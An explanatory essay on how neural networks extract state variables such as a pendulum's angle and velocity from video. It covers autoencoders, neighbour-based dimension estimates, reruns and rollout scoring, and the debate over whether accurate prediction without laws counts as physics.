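# State Variables Learned from Video, and Whether Learned Models of Motion Count as Physical Theory

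## What state variables are and what a physical theory adds

The state variables of a physical system are a smallest set of numbers that specifies its present condition and, together with the rule for how the system changes, determines its future. A pendulum on a stiff rod has two, the angle of the rod and its angular velocity, which is how fast and in which direction the angle is changing. Physicists have usually had to identify these quantities themselves, sometimes over centuries, before they could write laws relating them. In the 2020s, several groups have instead trained a neural network (a large adjustable function with many numerical weights) to predict video of a moving system, then examined the numbers inside it to try to find the state variables. This works well enough on pendulums to revive the old question in the philosophy of science of whether a model that predicts motion counts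 as physical theory or is only a curve that happens to fit the data.

The raw data are far bulkier than the state. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculate that a colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers. Nearly all of them are redundant because the background never changes, so anyone who knows the rod's angle can draw the whole frame. Yet the frame doesn't contain the rod's velocity, which is also needed to describe the state.

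### One frame and two

Motion blur aside, a frame with the pendulum's rod 20 degrees to the right of vertical looks the same whether the pendulum is swinging up, swinging down, or turning back at the end of its swing. A second frame distinguishes these cases. If the camera takes 60 frames a second and the rod is at 21.5 degrees in the next frame, the rod has moved 1.5 degrees in a sixtieth of a second, so its angular velocity is about 90 degrees per second, away from vertical. This is an average over the gap between frames, so it is accurate only if the gap is short compared with the time a swing takes.

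In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on simulated pendulum videos from Chen and colleagues' collection. Their network compressed short windows of video into two numbers. They fitted a probe, a simple model that estimates a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. With one frame per window, the probe recovered the angle accurately but the angular velocity badly. With two frames, the velocity error dropped sharply, and longer windows added no detectable predictive information.

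Commercial-scale video generators have a similar limit. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of them to show an object, such as a lamp, swinging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake, then tested them with the object released from rest at 60 degrees. Given a single frame, a generator called Hunyuan left the object hanging motionless at that angle, but it produced a swing when given two seconds of video ending in the same pose. The starting angle also mattered. From 10 or 20 degrees, close to the pose in which the training videos begin, all six generators produced a swing from one frame in at least 78 of 80 releases. The training videos all start with the object at rest, so zero velocity was a safe default near that pose.

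### The pendulum equation and its state space

Why do two frames suffice, and not three or four? The reason lies in the equation of motion. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, gives the equation for a pendulum with friction and a motor. Without either, it reduces to

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ

where θ is the angle from the downward vertical, θ″ the angular acceleration, g the strength of gravity and l the length of the rod. The mass cancels. The equation ties the acceleration to the angle, so nobody has to extract an acceleration from a third frame. Physicists call an equation of this kind second-order, because acceleration is a second derivative, and they can always rewrite it as a pair of first-order equations by treating velocity as a variable in its own right. With ω for the angular velocity:

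dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ

The top line only defines ω, and all the physics is in the bottom one. Put in the present θ and ω, and the pair gives the rate at which each is changing; take a small step in time, and repeat. In terms of frames a time Δt apart, the same recipe reads

next angle ≈ 2 × (current angle) − (previous angle) − (g/l) sin(current angle) × Δt²

with angles in radians. The simulated pendulum in the videos above takes about 1.16 seconds over a small swing, which makes g/l about 29 per second squared. If its rod stood at 20 degrees and then at 21.5, the following frame should have it at about 22.8: it would have reached 23 at constant speed, and gravity takes off a little under 0.2. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, make the same point about planets. When the time step is small enough, the next position depends on the current position and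 the previous one, and on nothing earlier.

The pendulum's state space is the set of all possible pairs (θ, ω), with one point for each state the system can be in. Since a full turn brings the rod back to where it was, this space is a cylinder, with the angle running around it and the velocity along it. The dynamics of the system is the rule that carries each state to the next. In continuous time, this rule can be written as a vector field, which assigns a direction and speed of change to every point of the state space. At (θ, ω), the pendulum's vector has the components ω and −(g/l) sin θ. On a plot, the arrows circle the point where the pendulum hangs still. Further out, where the pendulum has enough energy to go over the top, they run all the way around the cylinder. The pendulum is also motionless at 180 degrees and zero velocity, where the rod balances upside down and the slightest push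 sends it away. The length l and gravitational acceleration g are parameters rather than state variables because they stay constant throughout the motion.

A neural network can define a vector field in place of equations. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a method that extracts variables from video and then builds a "neural state vector field" over them.

The intrinsic dimension of a system is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point in its state space. It is two for the pendulum and four for a double pendulum, in which a second rod hangs from the end of the first. Angle and angular velocity are a convenient pair for the pendulum, but other pairs also work. A change of variables, which is an invertible relabelling of the states that keeps all the information, does not change the intrinsic dimension.

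The number of state variables also has a geometric meaning. A single frame can be treated as a point in a space with 49,152 axes. As the rod makes one full turn, that point traces a closed loop, which is one-dimensional regardless of the number of axes. Two successive frames together give a point in a space with 98,304 axes. Because velocity can vary independently of angle, these points spread out over a two-dimensional surface. Counting the state variables from video means measuring the dimension of that surface without having the equation.

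### How a network squeezes video

An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow layer in the middle. Its front half, the encoder, turns the input into a short list of numbers called the latent vector. Its back half, the decoder, builds an output from that list alone. The decoder's weights can store features that never vary, such as the background, but anything that changes from one moment to the next is missing from the output unless the latent vector encodes it.

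In the simplest design, the network reproduces its input. This is a poor task for studying motion, because a network can rebuild a single frame from the angle without the velocity. Martini and colleagues object more generally that the information needed to rebuild an image may not be the information that matters to the dynamics. Chen and colleagues instead give their network two consecutive frames and have it predict the next two.

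Training on prediction error then goes as follows. The weights start out more or less random, and so do the first outputs. A program compares each output with the frames that actually followed, pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences:

error = average of ‖decoder(encoder(current frames)) − next frames‖²

It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower this error, and repeats the cycle over many examples. Nobody has to label frames with angles or velocities, because the video's later frames serve as the correct answers. If the predictions are accurate on new videos, the information that distinguishes one future from another must have passed through the narrow layer.

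A network that predicts accurately may still have a latent vector that is long or that a person could not read. Chen and colleagues needed a second network to obtain what they call neural state variables, a latent vector whose length equals the estimated intrinsic dimension of the filmed system. Accuracy on one set of videos also does not establish what the network will do on others, because infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of frames and differ elsewhere. Which of these functions the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat this bias as the best evidence of what a network has learned, since it shows in how the network extrapolates from a small amount of data.

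### Data, predictor, variables, law

Filming a pendulum can lead to a record of data, a predictor, a set of variables or a law, and much of the argument about learned models concerns how much these differ. The record is the video, which shows what happened but not what would have happened from a different start. A predictor takes present frames and returns later ones, and feeding its output back in as the next input produces a long prediction called a rollout. The variables are the angle and the angular velocity, or an equivalent pair, and the law is the two equations above, which describe how those variables change. A law does less than a video predictor in one respect. Martini and colleagues remark that Newton's laws predict position and velocity, not the next video frame, which also depends on what a rod at a given angle looks like on camera. A program can also search for a law using variables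 that people have chosen. Kramer (2022), in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary on the work of Chen and colleagues, observes that earlier equation-finding programs, many of which relied on symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits given data), never tackled the "upstream" problem of which quantities to put in.

Planetary astronomy went through all of these. Tycho Brahe left a long record of observed planetary positions. Johannes Kepler used it to build a predictor, in which each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from Sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This greatly improved accuracy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Isaac Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the orbits, all built on ellipses and all about equally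 accurate, and Kepler's rules sometimes misplaced a planet by a quarter of the Moon's width. Astronomers could not choose between these methods by their predictions alone. Newton worked with the positions and velocities of the bodies and related them by a force law, under which a planet accelerates towards the Sun in inverse proportion to the square of its distance. He derived the ellipse from that law, and for faster bodies the parabola and the hyperbola. He also saw that no planet follows an exact ellipse, because the planets pull on one another, and in the following century the same law accounted for those departures and for the motion of the Moon. Liu and colleagues apply the contrast between Kepler and Newton to neural networks. A "Keplerian" network fits an ellipse to all the earlier points and continues the curve, while a "Newtonian" one computes a force from the current state.

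The pendulum shows a smaller version of the same difference. In the term −(g/l) sin θ, length and gravity are separate symbols, so the equation covers pendulums that nobody has filmed. With a rod four times as long, a small swing takes twice the time. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the original pendulum's swing takes about two and a half times as long. The 1,200 simulated videos that Martini and colleagues used all show a pendulum of the same length, with only the starting conditions varied, so a network could not learn from them what a longer rod does. That is a fault of the data as much as of the network, and a more varied set of videos might fix it, but a person who has the equation doesn't need those videos.

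### Two questions and three views

The first, empirical question is whether a network can find the state variables of a filmed system without being told what to look for. The second is whether the resulting model is physics, and in that debate even the word "prediction" is disputed. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that machine-learning models never make pure predictions, and that most of their successful outputs lean towards accommodation, which means fitting data already in hand. It still holds that such models can be strongly confirmed in other ways.

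One view is that accurate prediction is enough. In *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories*, Qin (2019) trained an algorithm on planetary orbits like those in Brahe's data, used it to predict other orbits correctly, and concluded that "Newton's laws are not needed." The opposing view is that prediction without laws is only curve fitting, or adjusting a flexible function until it reproduces the data, without claiming anything about what produces them. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) call the output of such models "naked predictions", meaning numbers with no account of what exists in the world. An intermediate view is that learned models are partial knowledge on the way to theory. Columbia Engineering (2022) presented the work of Chen and colleagues this way, explaining that people had always known that things move quickly or slowly,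 but Newton could arrive at F = ma only once velocity and acceleration had become definite quantities.

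## How a network extracts state variables from video

A network that predicts video well must encode the system's state in its thousands of internal numbers, but someone has to work out how many independent quantities those numbers represent and extract them. Chen and colleagues posted a method for doing both in December 2021. *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, the journal version (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), presents it as a way to determine how many state variables a system "is likely to have" and what they might be.

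The method first trains an autoencoder to predict frames. It then estimates how many independent quantities vary across the autoencoder's latent vectors, and trains a second autoencoder to compress those vectors to that many numbers.

### The first autoencoder

The first network takes its two frames side by side, as a single image of 128 by 256 pixels, and produces the next two in the same format. The encoder uses convolution, which means it slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Chen and colleagues list five main convolutional layers in their appendix. The first four each halve the height and width, leaving a grid of 8 by 16, and the fifth halves only the width. The final 8 by 8 grid has 128 filter readings at each position, or 8,192 numbers in total. The decoder reverses the process to draw the two later frames.

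A latent vector of 8,192 numbers is a twelfth of the size of the input, but still about two thousand times longer than the four numbers a double pendulum needs. The team also trained a version with a latent vector of 64 numbers. Minimizing prediction error doesn't push the network to compress further, because it can spread the four quantities over 64 or 8,192 numbers without predicting any worse.

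### Why a narrower layer does not give the count

Kramer describes the intrinsic dimension as the number of internal neurons the network needs for accurate predictions. One way to find it is to keep reducing the number of neurons until the predictions fail. If a network can accurately predict the motion of a single pendulum with two neurons but not with one, the intrinsic dimension is two.

In practice this doesn't work. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) report in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* that the original team found the output gets worse before the layer is down to the true dimension. Someone who stopped shrinking the layer as soon as the output got worse would therefore report too many variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, which two of the original team worked on, gives the same loss of accuracy as a reason for compressing in two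 steps.

The difficulty probably lies in training. A network with a four-number layer has to learn to locate the rods, infer their speeds, advance the motion and draw the result, all at once and through only four numbers. Good weights may exist, but training adjusts the weights in small steps and may never reach them. In the lecture slides *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, Huang (2023), one of the method's developers, describes the training as a problem that may have infinitely many equally good solutions, and suggests that the width of the latent layer affects which of them training tends to reach. A failure at width four may therefore mean that four numbers are too few for the system, or that they are enough but the training went badly.

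Chen and colleagues instead keep a wide layer, which trains well, and measure how many dimensions its latent vectors occupy. These vectors have 8,192 coordinates but can all lie on a surface of only two or four dimensions, like the points that represent pairs of frames in pixel space.

### Counting neighbours

One can measure the dimension of a surface from points scattered on it by counting a point's neighbours within different distances. If the points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the count. For points spread evenly over a sheet, the count quadruples, and for points evenly filling a solid, it grows eightfold. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r to the power d. This also holds for a curved sheet, as long as r is small enough for the sheet to look nearly flat.

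The estimator that the team used, which the statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel devised, works backwards from the growth to d. Suppose that the k-th nearest neighbour of a point lies at distance T_k. If counts grow as r^d, then any one of the closer neighbours has a probability (r/T_k)^d of lying within r. Now take the natural logarithm of T_k divided by that neighbour's own distance. The probability that this logarithm exceeds a value s is e^(−ds), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. On a line, then, the logarithm averages 1. On a sheet it averages 1/2, and in four dimensions 1/4. The average over the closer neighbours estimates 1/d, and its reciprocal estimates d:

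d ≈ 1 / [ (1/(k − 2)) × (log(T_k/T_1) + log(T_k/T_2) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))) ]

The sum contains k − 1 logarithms but is divided by k − 2, because the reciprocal of an average of random quantities tends to be too high. For exponentially distributed quantities, dividing by k − 2 removes this excess exactly.

For example, suppose a point has five neighbours at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24. These are the square roots of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r², as expected on a two-dimensional sheet. Dividing 2.24 by each of the four smaller distances and taking natural logarithms gives about 0.80, 0.46, 0.26 and 0.11, which add up to 1.63. Dividing this sum by k − 2 = 3 gives 0.54, and the reciprocal, about 1.8, is the estimated dimension. A single point with five neighbours gives only a rough estimate, but the estimate for a system averages over many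 latent vectors.

The same calculation can run on the raw frames without a network, but it is much less accurate. For the single pendulum, where the true value is 2, Huang reports an estimate of 3.65 from the raw images and 2.05 from the latent vectors. A likely reason is that once a thin rod has moved by more than its own width, it no longer overlaps its old position, and moving it further hardly changes the pixel difference. Many neighbours then sit at almost the same distance, so the logarithms are small and their reciprocal is large, which makes the estimate too high.

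### The nine systems

Chen and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, four simulated and five real. In the simplest simulation, a disc travels around a circle, and each of 1,100 videos has its own starting position and constant speed. Although constant, the speed counts as a state variable because the next position depends on it and two frames are enough to determine it. The second simulation, a single pendulum, has 1,200 videos. The third is an elastic double pendulum with a spring in place of its upper rod, so its state consists of two angles, the stretch of the spring, and the rates of change of all three. The fourth is a reaction–diffusion system, in which two interacting quantities spread through a plane and form a rotating spiral wave. The team cut a single run of it into 100 pieces.

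For the real systems, the team filmed a rigid double pendulum with an iPhone, making 100 videos of about 15 seconds. They kept 11 seconds of each, partly because a pendulum is easier to predict once it has lost most of its energy. They also filmed a swing stick, an ornament with two jointed aluminium sticks, and an air dancer, a figure that a fan repeatedly inflates and lets fall. The team's appendix describes the air dancer as a model 41 centimetres high, although Columbia Engineering described one in front of a used-car lot. It tended to stand stiffly upright on its own 9-volt battery, so the team disconnected the battery and ran the fan at 6.7 volts. They took the last two recordings, about four hours of a lava lamp and one hour of a fire, from YouTube.

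Later papers differ on whether the double pendulum videos were filmed or simulated. Zhang and colleagues list the system as simulated, but *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* describes the same iPhone recordings as the appendix, with the same arm lengths. The recordings are real, which makes the double pendulum a harder test than the single one. Real bearings have friction, so the usual four-variable equations, which omit it, describe the motion only approximately.

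| System | Origin | Known dimension | Raw frames (Huang) | Latent vectors (Chen and colleagues) | Rerun, 64-number latents (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | simulated | 2 | 3.67 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| Reaction–diffusion | simulated | 2 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | simulated | 2 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Rigid double pendulum | filmed | 4 | 7.08 | 4.71 | 3.52 |
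| Swing stick | filmed | 4 | 11.47 | 4.89 | 3.86 |
| Elastic double pendulum | simulated | 6 | 7.55 | 5.34 | 4.46 |
| Air dancer | filmed | unknown | 8.09 | 7.57 | 4.29 |
| Lava lamp | filmed | unknown | 7.99 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Fire | filmed | unknown | 20.10 | 24.70 | 10.39 |

### Rounding to even numbers

The second autoencoder needs a whole number of variables, and Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to an even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. They rounded the double pendulum's 4.7 to 4, and the estimates for the air dancer, lava lamp and fire to 8, 8 and 24.

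Ordinary rounding would give five state variables for the double pendulum, the swing stick and the elastic double pendulum, and all three would be wrong. The method's success on the harder known systems therefore depends on the rule about pairs as well as on the video. Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues, in *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, object that such rounding is subjective and invites confirmation bias.

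The rule has a sound basis for pendulums, since their equations are second-order. It's hard to see why it should apply to a flame or a lava lamp. Even the reaction–diffusion equations are first-order in time and don't pair positions with velocities. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* also reports an odd number, three, for a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which agrees with earlier mathematical work on that flow. That paper rounds to the nearest whole number and still gets four for the double pendulum, so its unrounded estimate presumably fell below 4.5.

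Chavelli and colleagues avoid the rounding by using the second network to determine the number of variables. They give it ten latent variables, arranged as five positions and their five rates of change, and add a penalty that drives any variable to zero unless it helps to rebuild the input. The number of variables left matched the known dimension in all five systems they tried. But because the variables are arranged in pairs, the answer was certain to be even. The number left also depends on a setting that controls how much weight rebuilding the input has relative to the penalty. They set it at 7 for the reaction–diffusion system, 17 for the single pendulum, 30 for the two systems with four variables and 50 for the elastic double pendulum. The setting rises with the known dimension, so someone with a video of a system whose dimension is unknown, such as a lava lamp, wouldn't know which value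 to use. *Learning Physics from Movies*, a 2025 conference abstract, instead finds the number of variables by compressing past and future frames while keeping as much as possible of the information they share.

### The rerun with shorter latent vectors

Zhang and colleagues (Lipson worked on both papers) ran the original method again on all nine datasets, this time fixing the latent vectors at 64 numbers to compare it fairly with their own method. The estimates for the three two-variable systems hardly changed. The double pendulum's estimate fell from 4.71 to 3.52, for which the nearest even number is still four. The elastic double pendulum's estimate fell to 4.46, which rounds to four under either rule, although the system has six variables. The estimates for the three unknown systems changed most. Rounded to the nearest even number, they fell from 8 to 4 for the air dancer, from 8 to 6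 for the lava lamp and from 24 to 10 for the fire.

For the double pendulum, the original estimate had a spread of ±0.03 and the rerun ±0.08, yet the two differ by 1.19, far more than these error margins. The spreads come from repeating the training on different random divisions of the data, so they don't include an error common to all the repeats, such as one caused by the width of the latent layer or some detail of the training. Columbia Engineering reported in 2022 that the program gave the same number of variables every time the team restarted it, although the variables themselves differed, but those restarts all used one set-up.

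A researcher can see that 4.46 is too low for a pendulum and look for the cause, but nobody can do that for the lava lamp, because its true number of variables is unknown. The known systems offer only limited reassurance, since none has more than six variables and the estimate for the one with six, the elastic double pendulum, was already low. The appendix compares five estimators on the same latent vectors, and for that system they give 5.34, 5.15, 5.13, 4.00 and 4.26. Levina and Bickel's estimator is the best of the five on this system, and probably the best overall, but all five estimates are below six.

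Large estimates from neighbour counts are also doubtful for a more general reason. The reasoning above holds only if neighbours are close enough for the surface between them to look flat. Halving the typical distance to a neighbour takes four times as many points in two dimensions, and 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as many in 24 dimensions. An hour of fire video at 24 frames a second has only about 86,000 frames, so most points have no very close neighbours.

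Zhang and colleagues' own method, TIDE, discourages latent variables from changing abruptly. It gave estimates of 4.02 for the rigid double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic one, and 3.60, 4.99 and 8.01 for the three unknown systems. They attribute the better match on the known systems to the smoother latent vectors. They may well be right, but TIDE also uses a different estimator, which accounts for the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

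It is reasonable to say that the filmed fire has more independent variation than the filmed lava lamp, since its figure is higher in every column of the table. But the figures do not establish that fire has 24 state variables. Two frames may not fix the state of a fire, because the camera records brightness and colour but not, for instance, how much fuel is left inside a log. If they do not, the estimate is a count of the ways in which pairs of frames vary in one recording, and the fire's full state may include more variables.

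### The second autoencoder

Once the count is settled, the rest is simple. For a double pendulum, the second autoencoder takes the 64-number latent vector, passes it through layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and squeezes it to four numbers. Its decoder expands these back to 64. The target is the latent vector that went in, and the error is the squared difference between the two. The second autoencoder never handles a pixel and makes no prediction, since the first network already does both. The complete path from one pair of frames to the next is

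2 frames → 64 numbers → 4 numbers → 64 numbers → next 2 frames

and the four numbers in the middle are the neural state variables.

This succeeds where direct narrowing fails because each network has less to learn. The first network discards the background and arranges the latent vectors on a surface of roughly the right dimension before the second one starts.

If four numbers are enough to rebuild the latent vectors, that supports the count of four but doesn't prove it. A function that is allowed to jump can pack two quantities into one number by alternating their digits, so that 0.35 and 0.82 become 0.3852. On the single pendulum, Zhang and colleagues found that the neural state variables broke up into separate patches and changed abruptly between consecutive moments of a smooth swing. Nothing in the training prevents these jumps, because the error depends only on how accurately the 64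 numbers are reconstructed. Researchers study separately whether the variables resemble angles and velocities, by regressing the known quantities on them.

### Long rollouts and how to score them

Chen and colleagues tested the usefulness of a small set of variables on rollouts, in which the network repeatedly predicts new frames from its own output. Each pass through the network advances the video by two frames, so predicting one second of video at 60 frames per second takes 30 passes. Each pass after the first starts from the imperfect output of the one before. Huang says the predicted video usually looks good at first, then becomes blurred or badly distorted, or shows only the plain background.

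Pixel error is a poor measure of how well a predicted frame preserves the system's state. Suppose a pendulum covers 500 pixels, each differing from the background by one unit. A predicted frame with no pendulum is wrong at those 500 pixels, for a squared error of 500. A frame with a sharp pendulum in the wrong place, not overlapping the true one, is wrong at those pixels and at the 500 it covers instead, for a squared error of 1,000. The empty frame scores better even though it shows nothing about the pendulum's state.

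The team scored predicted frames by physical quantities. A vision program finds the pendulum's arms by their colour, measures their angles, and calculates velocities and energy. In the appendix, the team uses this program to compare the network's single predictions for the simulated pendulum with two crude baselines, one that repeats the input frames and one that continues the motion at constant speed. The network's average error in the angle is 0.22 degrees, against 10.09 for repeating the frames and 0.67 for constant speed. Its error in angular velocity is about 19 degrees per second, against 37 for either baseline. Much of the network's velocity error may come from the measurement, because two independent angle errors of 0.22 degrees, a sixtieth of a second apart, would produce about as much.

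The energy results for the single pendulum are less favourable. The network's average error is 0.15 joules, while repeating the old frames gives an error of only 0.10, contrary to the appendix's claim that the network outperforms both baselines. The simulated pendulum has no friction, so its energy never changes and repeated frames automatically keep the right energy. The network isn't guaranteed to conserve energy, and a small error on each pass could add up over a long rollout.

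The vision program cannot measure an angle in a frame too blurred to show a recognisable arm, and leaving such frames out would make the worst rollouts look better than they are. The team therefore also reports a reject ratio, the share of predicted frames in which the program fails to find the pendulum, adjusted for the real frames in which it also fails. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* repeats the comparison. Predictions that pass through the neural state variables stay stable with no rejections, while those that pass through only the 64-number or 8,192-number latent vectors do worse.

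The appendix gives a mathematical argument for why a narrower channel should give steadier predictions. In this argument, the genuine frame pairs form a thin surface in the space of possible images. The first assumption is that one pass, starting from a genuine pair, lands within a small distance ε of that surface. The second is that every image the rollout produces gets a code, meaning a setting of the neural state variables, that some genuine pair also gets. Under these assumptions, the decoder only works from codes that belong to genuine pairs, so its output is always within ε of the surface, however long the rollout runs. The second assumption is much less safe with 64 numbers, because genuine frames occupy a four-dimensional part of a 64-dimensional space, which leaves 60 other directions in which a small error can grow.

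The second assumption is the weak point, because having the right number of dimensions removes the spare directions but doesn't guarantee that a code stays within the region that real frames occupy. For example, a rollout might drift to the code for a pendulum swinging faster than any in the videos. The conclusion is also only about whether the output looks like a pendulum. A network that returned the same sharp picture on every pass would satisfy both assumptions without predicting the pendulum's motion.

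The narrow channel loses some accuracy because each pass through four numbers discards a little detail. To address this, Chen and colleagues use a hybrid scheme that makes several predictions through the wide latent vector, then one through the neural state variables, and repeats. The wide steps are more accurate, and the narrow step brings the rollout back towards the surface before it has strayed far. On the double pendulum, Huang reports that the four-number and hybrid schemes are both more stable than the wide ones, and that the hybrid is also more accurate. Varying the number of wide steps before each narrow one from three to six made little difference.

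The successor method avoids repeated decoding and encoding. It fits a vector field to a smoothed version of the variables, follows the field from the starting state, and draws frames only when they are needed. According to *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, this is more accurate over long stretches than either kind of rollout, and about as stable. Training the field by comparing whole predicted trajectories with real ones gave much better long predictions than fitting it to the change between neighbouring moments. For short predictions, the two worked about equally well.

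This scoring can't be applied directly to the air dancer, the lava lamp or the fire, which have no arm whose angle a program could measure. For these, Chen and colleagues trained another small network to predict the next values of the neural state variables from the present ones, and used its error to indicate whether a rollout had become unstable. The indicator depends on the learned variables, including how many there are, and the rerun did not reproduce the reported counts of 8 or 24.

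## The view that accurate prediction is enough

Nobody knows how many state variables a fire or a lava lamp has, so the main way to judge a learned model of either is to check its predictions. On one view of science, this is the right way to judge every model, and a model that predicted every observation would count as physics even if it contained no law. Hong Qin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, defended this view after training a network on planetary orbits.

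### Learning an action from six orbits

Qin's network learns the components of a quantity called the action, from which the orbits follow, rather than learning the orbits directly. The action is a number that a physicist can calculate for any path an object might take between two fixed points. On the path the object really takes, the action is stationary, which means that bending the path very slightly leaves the action almost unchanged.

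If time runs in steps, the action is a sum with one term, L(current position, next position), for each step. Any position in the middle of the path appears in two of these terms, so the action is stationary if

∂L(previous, current)/∂current + ∂L(current, next)/∂current = 0

Anyone who has the function L and two successive positions can solve this equation for the third, then move along one step and repeat. For a pendulum, the right function is

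L = ½ × ((next angle − current angle)/Δt)² + (g/l) × cos(current angle)

which is the energy of motion minus the energy of height, up to a constant factor. Putting it into the condition gives the same frame-by-frame recipe for the next angle as the pendulum's equation of motion.

Physicists normally start from a known L and calculate the motion. Qin instead started from recorded positions and had a program adjust a flexible function L until the condition nearly held at every step. In an early trial, L was a polynomial with 45 adjustable coefficients, fitted to 51 points from a single run. The motion resembled that of a ball rolling back and forth across a wide valley with two shallow dips in its floor. The learned function correctly predicted how the ball would move if it started inside either dip and never left it.

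For the planets, L was a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units each. Its inputs were a planet's two coordinates at one moment and at the next, about 2.9 days later. Qin trained it on the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres. Qin compares these data to those Kepler inherited from Brahe, but Qin's data were much easier to work with. Qin generated them by solving Newton's equations, so they were exact positions relative to the Sun. Brahe had measured directions in the sky from a moving Earth, and Kepler had to work out the Earth's own orbit before he could place the other planets.

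A low training error would not show that the network had learned anything useful. A constant L satisfies the condition perfectly, because its derivatives are all zero, but it predicts nothing. Qin's evidence is therefore how well the network predicted orbits that were not in its training data. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2024), in *Learning of discrete models of variational PDEs from data*, later added terms to the training that favour functions whose equations a computer can solve reliably.

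### Predicting other orbits

Qin had the trained network predict the path of a probe launched from a point on the Earth's orbit at about 34, 38, 42 and 45 kilometres per second. The Earth moves at about 29 kilometres per second there. The two slower launches put the probe on long ellipses, and the two faster ones let it escape from the Sun on a parabola and a hyperbola. In all four cases the predicted path closely followed the one calculated from Newton's laws, and the results were similar for launches from Mercury's orbit. This is impressive because every training orbit was a closed ellipse. Qin points out that Kepler had thought escaping bodies obeyed different laws from orbiting ones.

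The predictions were less accurate where the network had no data. Jupiter, the outermost training planet, is about five times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and small errors appeared beyond about seven times the Earth's distance. When Qin removed Ceres, no training orbit remained between 1.8 and 4.5 times the Earth's distance, and the predicted paths through that gap became noticeably worse.

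Qin replies that nobody can know the gravitational field in a region without observations there, since it might contain an unknown body, and that anyone using the Newtonian calculation is simply assuming the region is empty. The network needs no such assumption and could learn the field, whatever it was, once data arrived. The logic is fair, but the region was in fact empty in the simulation, and someone who needed a prediction before the data arrived would have done better with the Newtonian calculation.

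A preliminary test with noisy data also went fairly well. Qin added random errors of about 0.001 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and smoothed the data before training. These errors are substantial compared with the effect of the Sun's pull, which in one time step shifts the Earth by only about 0.0025 of that distance from where it would otherwise have gone. The predicted orbits did not change substantially, although Qin calls the resulting error "not negligible".

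### Prediction as the goal of science

"I would argue that the ultimate goal of any scientist is prediction," Qin said in a press release from the Princeton laboratory, which SciTechDaily published as *New Machine Learning Theory Raises Questions About the Very Nature of Science* (2021). Qin added that someone who could perfectly predict a planet's orbit would not need Newton's laws. Qin accepted that this person would, in a sense, understand less than someone who knew the laws, but held that in practice they would be doing no less.

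This view is most attractive where the known laws are of little help. Qin works on fusion, in which magnetic fields confine a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. The plasma moves on many scales at once, and researchers don't always know which equations govern the process they are studying. If a model learned from data predicts the plasma's behaviour, it would be odd to wait for a law before using it.

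The physics blog post *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, from 4gravitons, sets out another argument, a pragmatist one, and then qualifies it. If a true theory is one that people can use to predict the results of their actions, it's not obvious why the Standard Model of particle physics should count as true and a language model that predicts text should not. The post answers that a good theory also applies far from the data that produced it, which a black box alone does not. But it adds that scientists often treat their own simulations as black boxes, for example by running a climate model under many conditions and looking for patterns in the output.

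*AI as statistical methods for imperfect theories* gives a different reason to rely on predictions. Standard statistical tests of a hypothesis are sound only if the underlying model is correct, and scientific models usually leave something out. But people can check a model's predictions on new data even if its assumptions are wrong. According to the paper, science has often advanced by reasoning about what a faulty model failed to predict.

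### Saving the phenomena

Qin's view has a long history. Greek astronomers spoke of "saving the phenomena", meaning finding combinations of circular motions that reproduced the observed paths of the planets. The French physicist Pierre Duhem used the phrase as the title of a 1908 history, in which he argued that astronomers who had treated the circles as devices for calculation understood physical theory better than Kepler and Galileo, who wanted the true causes. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, published in 1906, he had defined a theory as a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that a theory is an explanation.

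Duhem therefore supports Qin only in part. He would not have objected to the lack of an explanation, but he wanted a theory to follow from a few principles. Qin's planetary network has nearly 1,900 adjustable numbers, while Newton's account of the same orbits needs a single constant for the strength of the Sun's pull.

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), is the best-known modern position of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, it holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. Scientific realists hold that science also aims at truth about unobservable things, such as electrons.

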